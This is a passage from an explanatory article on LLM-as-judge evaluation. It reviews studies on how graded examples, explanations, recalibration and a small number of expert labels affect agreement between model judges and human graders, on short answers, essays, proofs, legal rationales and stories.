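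Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the prompted models on the smoking question, where its scores were off by an average of 0.91 points. On a very similar question about anaemia, it was by far the least accurate, with an average error of 3.86 points. There it credited more than five of the ten points to answers that contained none of them. The prompts were originally written for GPT-4o, which may partly explain these errors. A teacher who tested Claude only on the smoking question would not have found this problem.

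### Examples that come with explanations

Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*, measured what explanations add to graded examples. Their system, Inquizzitor, uses GPT-4o to grade science and computing tasks by 11- and 12-year-olds in Nashville. The researchers built up the prompt in stages:

1. The first prompt had the task, background and instructions, but no examples.
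2. The second added one answer with full credit and one with none.
3. The third added explanations that quoted the relevant part of each example and linked it to the rubric.
4. For one task, the researchers looked for patterns in the judge's mistakes on 20 other answers, clarified the rubric and added another example.

They kept 50 answers per task for testing. The table shows weighted kappa, with the percentage of exact matches in brackets:

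| Prompt | Rules for rainfall and runoff | Finding errors in a program | Comparing designs fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.913 (62%) | 0.923 (72%) | 0.897 (82%) |
| Two examples | 0.936 (68%) | 0.945 (74%) | 0.807 (78%) |
| Two examples with explanations | 0.960 (72%) | 0.961 (78%) | 0.849 (78%) |
| Changes based on errors | – | – | 0.906 (86%) |
| Agreement between people | 0.866 | 0.941 | 0.907 |

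Explanations raised kappa on all three tasks. Examples without explanations lowered it on the third, but this is weak evidence of harm because exact matches fell only from 41 to 39 and the 95% confidence intervals extend at least 0.10 on either side of each kappa. The final prompt for that task reached 43 exact matches, two more than the prompt with no examples, so the extra work may not have improved agreement.

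The explanations may also have helped both by showing the judge why an answer earned its score and by giving it a pattern of reasoning to follow before scoring. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

A second study shows that explanations don't guarantee a gain. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, Han and colleagues (2025) built GradeRAG around GPT-4o-mini. For each answer, the system looks up relevant passages from science standards and grading guides, and similar answers with an expert's score and reasons. The expert gave one of these answers, about mixing coconut oil with lye, partial credit because the pupil claimed that a reaction had occurred and cited data, but didn't use the data to show that new substances had formed.

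Chu and colleagues tested three questions, with 31 to 47 answers each. The judge gave separate scores for core ideas (scientific content), practices (such as arguing from evidence) and crosscutting concepts (ideas shared by several sciences). This table averages the accuracy over the three questions:

| Added to the prompt | Core ideas | Practices | Crosscutting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 52.7% | 62.8% |
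| Background passages | 53.8% | 58.2% | 75.9% |
| Three examples | 67.5% | 42.3% | 50.6% |
| Six examples | 68.2% | 46.6% | 56.7% |
| Passages and three examples | 68.2% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Passages and six examples | 72.2% | 49.5% | 56.0% |

Examples greatly improved the scores for core ideas but worsened those for the other two. Average kappa rose from 0.08 to 0.31 for core ideas with three examples and fell from 0.17 to 0.08 for practices. An example can easily show which facts a good answer contains, but it may be harder to learn from one how well a pupil should connect evidence to a claim, because two answers can use nearly the same words and deserve different scores.

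Some of the gain from the background passages is misleading. On the first question, they raised accuracy for crosscutting concepts from 73.9% to 95.7%, one of the largest improvements in the study, but kappa fell from 0.07 to 0. Nearly all the pupils deserved the lowest score, and the judge seems to have given it to everyone.

### Essays

Examples have produced larger gains on essays. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), 12 examples, two for each score, raised a judge's weighted kappa from 0.566 to 0.717 and its exact matches from 49% to 54%. The weighted kappa of a system of several cooperating judges rose about as much, from 0.592 to 0.745. Both gains are about as large as the loss from removing three examples in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*.

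Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had less success. They used 101 school-leaving exams, each with two texts and marks from one human grader. Grades run from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). Three of the four models they tried were too unreliable or too uniform in their grades, so most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B.

They supplied marked exams in two ways. In one, the judge simply read them. In the other, which the researchers call few-shot, the judge first guessed the grades of each marked exam and then saw the correct ones. This table gives the main results for the final grade:

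| Prompt | Weighted kappa | Exact matches | Exams included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, no examples | 0.29 | 20.8% | 101 |
| Reads the most similar marked exam | 0.48 | 30.8% | 78 |
| Reads the best, an average and the worst exam | 0.46 | 28.0% | 100 |
| Guesses three exams, from best to worst | 0.40 | 25.7% | 101 |
| Guesses five exams, one per grade | 0.25 | 22.5% | 80 |
| Guesses three exams and also reasons | 0.23 | 32.8% | 58 |

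The last column is inferred from the percentages. For example, 32.8% matches 19 out of 58 exams, but no whole number out of 101. The results for the different prompts therefore seem to cover different sets of exams, perhaps because some replies were unusable. This makes the top kappa of 0.48 and the result for reasoning hard to compare with the rest.

The guessing method did better on the separate marks for content, structure, language and style. Between them, two versions of it had the highest kappa on five of the eight. Llama gave the top grade only with this method. With reasoning, the judge seemed to match the human grade exactly more often but have lower kappa, which would mean that its misses were larger. The best prompt matched the human grade on only about a third of exams.

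The order of the examples also affected the grades. The judge graded too harshly when it saw the five exams from best to worst, and too generously when it saw them from worst to best. In both cases, its grades moved towards the last example, as GPT-3's labels did in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. So this bias still affects at least one much newer model.

Kubesch and colleagues conclude that long texts need fewer examples than short ones, but their kappas don't clearly support this. With the guessing method, five example exams did worse than three on every separate mark, for both short and long texts.

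### Proofs

The clearest harm from an example comes from a university course in which students write mathematical proofs. Before their main study, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared four prompts for o3-mini, a reasoning model. The plain prompt had the problem, the rubric and the student's answer. Each of the others added one thing. The table shows how often the judge chose the same rubric level as a teaching assistant:

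| Added to the prompt | Short answers | Long proofs, solution | Long proofs, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 35% | 65% |
| One graded example | 45% | 13% | 25% |
| The instructor's solution | 55% | 40% | 60% |
| A request to explain its reasoning | 50% | 28% | 50% |

On short answers, the prompt that included the instructor's solution did best, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 40 answers. That would put it about three answers ahead of the plain prompt and two ahead of the prompt that asked for reasoning. Asking for reasoning may have added little because o3-mini already reasons before it replies.

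The drop on long proofs is much larger. Nearly all of it came from proofs without mistakes, where agreement on the quality of the solution fell from 48% to 5%. Agreement on proofs with mistakes stayed at 21%. After seeing the example, the judge apparently marked down almost every correct proof. If the example was a flawed proof with a low mark, it may have led the judge to look for similar flaws, but the researchers don't describe the example.

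The number of examples may matter more than the length of the work. Length can't be the whole explanation, because examples often helped with essays, which are also long. A single example shows only one point on the scale, while the essay judges usually saw both strong and weak work. In the medical study by Croxford and colleagues, a small Llama model also became far too strict after one example. But one example isn't always harmful, since the Austrian judge did well with a single similar exam.

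In their main study, Mahinpei and colleagues gave o3-mini the instructor's solution and compared its grades with those of teaching assistants on 30 student answers to a five-part problem. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same level for the student's solution 87% of the time. o3-mini matched the graduate assistants 67% of the time overall. On the last part, it matched them only 33% of the time, while the two groups of assistants matched each other 93% of the time.

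The judge often found real mistakes but took off more marks for them than the assistants did. It also took off marks for skipped steps that the course allows, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's, although the prompt said twice that answers didn't have to match. Graded examples should be able to teach conventions about skipped steps. A fairer test would use several proofs, including one that skips steps and still gets full marks, with the marker's reasons attached.

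### Do examples mainly show how marks are spread?

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) argues that the main information a set of examples provides is how marks are distributed. Its researchers used only zero-shot prompts, but some of the prompts described this distribution. If this is right, a teacher could replace several long example essays with a sentence such as "about one in ten essays gets the top grade".

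The Austrian exams partly support this, since Llama avoided the top grade until it had worked through marked exams. But other results don't fit. In the biology study, half of the examples contained the point, whether there were two or ten. More examples therefore gave GPT-4o no new information about how common each mark was, but its errors still fell by more than a quarter on average. The explanations in Cohn and colleagues' prompts didn't change the mix of scores either, yet kappa rose on all three tasks.

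The spread of marks also can't explain why examples helped GPT-4o-mini grade core ideas but hurt its grading of practices. In that case, the judge needed information about what separates one score from the next. A teacher can check which kind of information is missing by first adding only the sentence about how common each mark is. If agreement on held-out answers barely improves, the teacher can then try adding marked answers with reasons, especially partly correct answers to the same question.

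## What can be done with only a few dozen expert labels?

Schools have plenty of marked answers, but in many fields a developer can afford only a few dozen expert labels. These are enough to provide some examples for the prompt and to detect a badly biased judge. They are usually too few to show that one prompt is slightly better than another.

### Four uses for a label

| Use | What the developer does | Main risk when labels are few |
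|---|---|---|
| Example | Shows the item and its score in the prompt | One odd label affects every verdict |
| Tuning | Compares prompts, or looks for mistakes to fix | The winning prompt may have been lucky |
| Recalibration | Fits a correction from the judge's scores to the expert's | The correction may fit noise |
| Test | Compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's | The margin of error is wide |

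A label used to develop the judge, such as by serving as an example or guiding tuning, can't also test it fairly. Suppose a developer has 60 pass-or-fail labels and uses 5 as examples, 15 for tuning and 40 for testing. The judge might match the expert on all 20 labels used for examples and tuning, but on only 32 of the 40 test labels. Its agreement would be 80% on the test labels, but would appear to be 87% if all 60 were counted.

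The 15 tuning labels are better for finding mistakes than for ranking prompts. If ten prompts all have a true agreement rate of 80% and make independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one will match about 14 of the 15 labels (94%) on average. A developer who looked only at that score would overestimate how often the prompt agrees with experts.

Even the 40 test labels give a rough answer. The usual 95% interval for 80% agreement is

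0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 40) = 0.80 ± 0.12

or about 68% to 92%. Kappa is just as uncertain. The kappa of 0.38 in the opening example had an interval of 0.14 to 0.63 with 100 labels, and with 40 labels it would run from about 0 to 0.77. Leniency is harder still to measure. If the expert fails a quarter of the items, the test contains only ten failing answers, and a judge that catches eight of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

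Comparing two prompts on the same 40 items is more sensitive than comparing two separate percentages, because only the verdicts that change matter. Say a new prompt corrects five verdicts and spoils two. If the prompts were equally good, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, is

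p = 2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 ≈ 0.45

so the gain could easily be luck. The old prompt was right on 32 items, which leaves only eight verdicts to correct. Even if the new prompt corrected all eight and spoiled two, p would be 0.11. With 160 test labels and the same rates of change (20 corrected, eight spoiled), p would be about 0.04.

If the old and new prompts cost the same, the new one is still probably the better choice for the developer. But the result doesn't justify announcing an improvement or paying much more for each judgment.

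### One expert and 30 documents

One study of human rights rulings had too few labels to settle whether examples helped. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied software that picks out the passages behind a prediction that the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. They used ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. A legal expert and two automatic methods each picked passages from every case, which gave 30 sets. A second expert then judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to conclude that a violation had occurred.

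Three open models answered the same two questions, first without examples and then with four. The examples were the expert's verdicts and comments on the four other cases about the same right, so each label could serve as an example for other cases and still test the judge on its own case. Someone with 60 labels could do the same and test on all 60, though this would measure a method of building prompts rather than one fixed prompt.

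The table shows Cohen's kappa with the expert, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, four examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
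| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |

Namazov and colleagues note that nearly every setting with examples reached "fair" agreement on sufficiency (a kappa of at least 0.2), but two of the three judges had also reached that level without examples. Adding examples raised Gemma's kappa on both sufficiency and support, and lowered Llama's on both. No judge given examples reached 0.2 on support.

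The intervals are too wide to trust any of these changes. With examples, Gemma's agreement on sufficiency could be worse than chance or moderately good. The uncertainty may be greater than the intervals suggest, since the 30 sets of passages come from only ten cases. Agreement between experts can't be measured on these two questions, because only one expert answered them. On the related task of deciding whether individual passages supported a violation, agreement between the legal experts had alphas of 0.73 and 0.53.

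Examples had a clearer effect on how much the judges agreed with each other. On sufficiency, the kappa between Gemma and Mixtral rose from 0.19 without examples to 0.52 with the expert's brief comments, and to 0.87 when the researchers polished the wording of those comments. Yet each model's kappa with the expert was still only about 0.2. A developer without expert labels could easily have mistaken the higher agreement between the models for a success.

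### Examples or recalibration?

The next question is whether a few dozen labels do more good in the prompt or in a correction afterwards. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, three open models rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They rated clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 2. The few-shot prompts used up to three rated examples for each language and quality, or 36 at most. The researchers also trained the models on 5,683 human ratings, in some versions with nearly 3,000 preferences between answers as well. This table shows the correlation with human ratings:

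| Judge | No examples | Up to three examples | Best after training, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 0.106 | 0.184 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.107 |

For two of the three models, a handful of examples did at least as well as training on thousands of ratings, but all these correlations are very low. In another collection from the same study, three people rated every answer, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.36 to 0.47. The people who rated the health answers were probably not medical experts, since the instructions defined accuracy as a general perception of whether the information seemed trustworthy.

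The researchers also picked their examples from a large pool, taking the shortest ones while rotating through the possible scores. Someone with only 36 labels would not have that choice.

Recalibration did much worse with few labels. The researchers took two of the trained judges and fitted a straight-line correction for each quality, using different numbers of human-rated items. The table shows the correlation on the remaining items:

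| Judge | No correction | 10 labels | 20 labels | 40 labels | 80 labels | 160 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.154 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

For a single quality, fitting a straight line can lower the correlation only by reversing the order of the scores. Here the researchers fitted a separate line for each of four qualities and then pooled the results, so errors in the lines distorted how scores for one quality compared with scores for another. With ten labels and a judge this weak, some lines probably also sloped the wrong way.

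Simple corrections are still worth trying. Van den Burg and colleagues got large gains from relabelling, though with up to 100 labels per task. A developer with fewer can still correct a constant offset, which requires estimating only one number. If the differences between judge and expert have a standard deviation of one point, the average offset estimated from 15 labels has a standard error of 0.26 points. That is precise enough to correct a judge that scores a full point too high, but not one that is off by a quarter of a point.

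### Asking the experts for rules

Experts can also spend their time writing down what they look for. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, tried this with oil and gas drilling reports. A model wrote a sentence about each operation from sensor data, and a judge compared it with a reference sentence, scoring the match from 0 to 10. They tested three protocols:

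1. A simple prompt asks for one score.
2. A structured prompt lists eight criteria with weights, and the judge combines them itself.
3. The judge applies the same eight criteria, and a separate program combines the results.

A match on the main operation counts for 50% of the score, while minor details count for 6.25%. Judges with 70 billion parameters or more agreed better with human experts when given the structured prompts than when given the simple one. Small judges agreed less well with the experts when given the structured prompts. Benzine and colleagues believe that small models misapply the criteria and that the structure then locks in their errors.

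The reports use abbreviations such as "rih", for "run in hole", which means lowering equipment into the well. If a small judge misreads this as drilling, it may mark the main operation as a mismatch, and an otherwise perfect sentence then loses half its score. Having a program add up the scores prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the total will still include this error.

You can learn more from a few labels if the experts mark each criterion separately. When the judge gives a 5 and the expert a 10, the totals don't show whether the judge misread one important term or made several small mistakes. With eight criteria, 15 sentences yield 120 verdicts to compare. They provide less information than 120 independent labels, because mistakes on the same sentence tend to go together, but they can show that one criterion accounts for most of the disagreement. If the judge is misreading an abbreviation,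 for example, an expert could add a line to the prompt explaining it.

### A tuned judge on new material

A judge can do well on the labels used to build it and then fail on different work, as a short-story judge did in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The researchers had 97 stories that people had rated from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. They took the graded examples from a fifth of the stories and used the rest to compare six setups, which used three models and five, seven or ten examples.

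One of the six setups also asked for reasoning. With Llama 3.1 70B and ten examples, reasoning raised the correlation with human ratings for narrative complexity from 0.568 to 0.664, but lowered it for the other four qualities. The final judge used the setup that had done best on each quality. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.646, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier zero-shot judge based on GPT-4o. The 0.646 is probably too high, because the same labels were used to choose the setups and to measure the result.

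The researchers then gave the judge 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, a reasoning model and an ordinary model had each written a story from the same premise. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair and chose the story they preferred.

| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
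| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
| All | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

The readers hardly agreed with one another. Their alpha averaged 0.07, compared with about 0.72 for raters of the original stories. A later version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives wider intervals for the readers' preferences than the first version did, and all three intervals now include 50%.

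The 59 out of 60 result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because if 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose GPT-5 every time. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence, because readers slightly preferred the ordinary model there and the judge still chose the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs.

The new pairs were also harder to tell apart. The original collection mixed human stories with stories by weaker models from 2023, so the gaps in quality were large. When all the items are of similar quality, a judge's correlation with human ratings falls even if its errors stay the same size. If quality varied only 30% as much as before, a correlation of 0.65 would drop to about 0.25. Smaller gaps in quality would make the judge's choices noisier, but they wouldn't by themselves push nearly all of those choices in one direction.

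Style may be part of the cause. Stories with shorter sentences got higher engagement scores (the correlation with sentence length was −0.70), and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o. But the two DeepSeek models barely differ in sentence length, so something else must also have affected the judge's scores.

A small test with fresh expert labels would have caught this. Suppose an expert labels 20 of the new pairs and prefers each model's story ten times, while the judge chooses the reasoning model's story 19 times. The judge and the expert then disagree on at least nine pairs, nearly always in the same direction, and a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Twenty labels are enough to reveal a bias this large, though too few to establish a small gain from a new prompt. It therefore makes sense to save some of the labelling budget for when the judge starts grading a new model's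 work.

### Which items should the experts label?

Which items experts should label depends on how the labels will be used. Borderline cases make informative examples, and suspected mistakes are useful for tuning, but a test should represent the work the judge will grade. A judge tested only on difficult items will look worse than it is.

The standard way to get a representative test is to pick items at random, but a random set of 20 can easily be unusual. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other language models to find a better set:

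1. The judge and several other models score all the items.
2. A program measures how well the judge agrees with the other models on the whole collection.
3. It draws 20 random sets of the size that the experts can afford to label.
4. It keeps the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole collection.
5. The experts label only that set, and the developer measures the judge's agreement with them.

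The idea is that if a set of items is representative of how much models agree with each other, it is probably also representative of how much they agree with people. Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical texts. Experts could label between 5 and 50 of 300 items. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

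These averages come from repeating the procedure 40 times, but a developer does it once. In a single attempt, the method's estimate beat the random one only 53.8% of the time. The method helped most with very few labels. For the intraclass correlation, its estimate beat the random one in 64% of single attempts with five labels and 48% with 50.

The paper's largest reported saving is $1,041.67, on a set of medical texts where 25 labels were as useful as 50. This assumes that each label takes five minutes and that experts charge $500 an hour. At more ordinary rates the saving is small, but the method is cheap to try because the extra scores come from models.

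The method could fail where models make the same mistakes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, LLM judges agreed with one another on two subjective qualities about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of that level. A set can be typical according to every model and still leave out the cases that matter to experts. The usual formula for a 95% interval also assumes random selection, so it no longer applies exactly.

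### Adding the judge's scores to the experts'

Sometimes the goal is to learn how good a system's answers are on average, and the judge is only a means to that. The developer can then have the judge score everything and use the expert labels to correct its average:

estimated expert average = judge's average on all items + average of (expert − judge) on the labelled items

A more general version of this idea is called prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's constant bias, but whether it saves labels depends on the correlation r between judge and expert. If their scores are equally spread out and there are many unlabelled items, n labels are worth n / [2(1 − r)] labels used on their own. A version that gives a weak judge less weight can, at best, make them worth n / (1 − r²). For 60 labels:

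| Correlation between judge and expert | Simple correction | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 37 | 62 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.69 | 97 | 115 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 316 |

At a correlation of 0.69, the median in the review of medical judges, the judge nearly doubles the value of the labels. At 0.18, about what Sarvam-M reached with examples, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 60 expert scores. A few dozen labels give only a rough estimate of r, so a developer can't be sure which row applies.

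### Sending uncertain cases to experts

If each verdict matters, experts can instead review the cases where the judge seems uncertain. Suppose a judge grades 300 answers, 80% of them correctly, and an expert has time to review 60. The developer runs the judge several times, and its verdict varies on 60 of the answers. The judge is right on 33 of those, and on 207 of the 240 where its verdict stays the same.

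| The expert reviews | Final share correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| 60 answers at random | 84% |
| The 60 uncertain answers | 89% |
| 45 uncertain answers and 15 of the others, at random | 87% |

Reviewing only the uncertain answers gives the best result here, but it leaves 33 confident mistakes unreviewed. The last option lowers accuracy by about two points but provides a check on such mistakes. Fifteen answers are too few to measure the rate of confident mistakes precisely, but they would probably reveal a very high one. The random answers can also be used in a later test, whereas the uncertain ones would make the judge look worse than it is.

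All this depends on the judge being less sure when it is wrong. Reasoning can make a judge overconfident, as it did GPT-4o on MT-Bench, and then its verdicts vary on fewer of its mistakes. Disagreement between different judges isn't a reliable signal either. Every setup in the story judge favored the reasoning models, so a developer who sent only disputed pairs to readers would have missed most of the problem. In the human rights study, Gemma and Mixtral agreed almost perfectly on sufficiency after reading the polished comments, so the expert would have had hardly any disputed cases to review.
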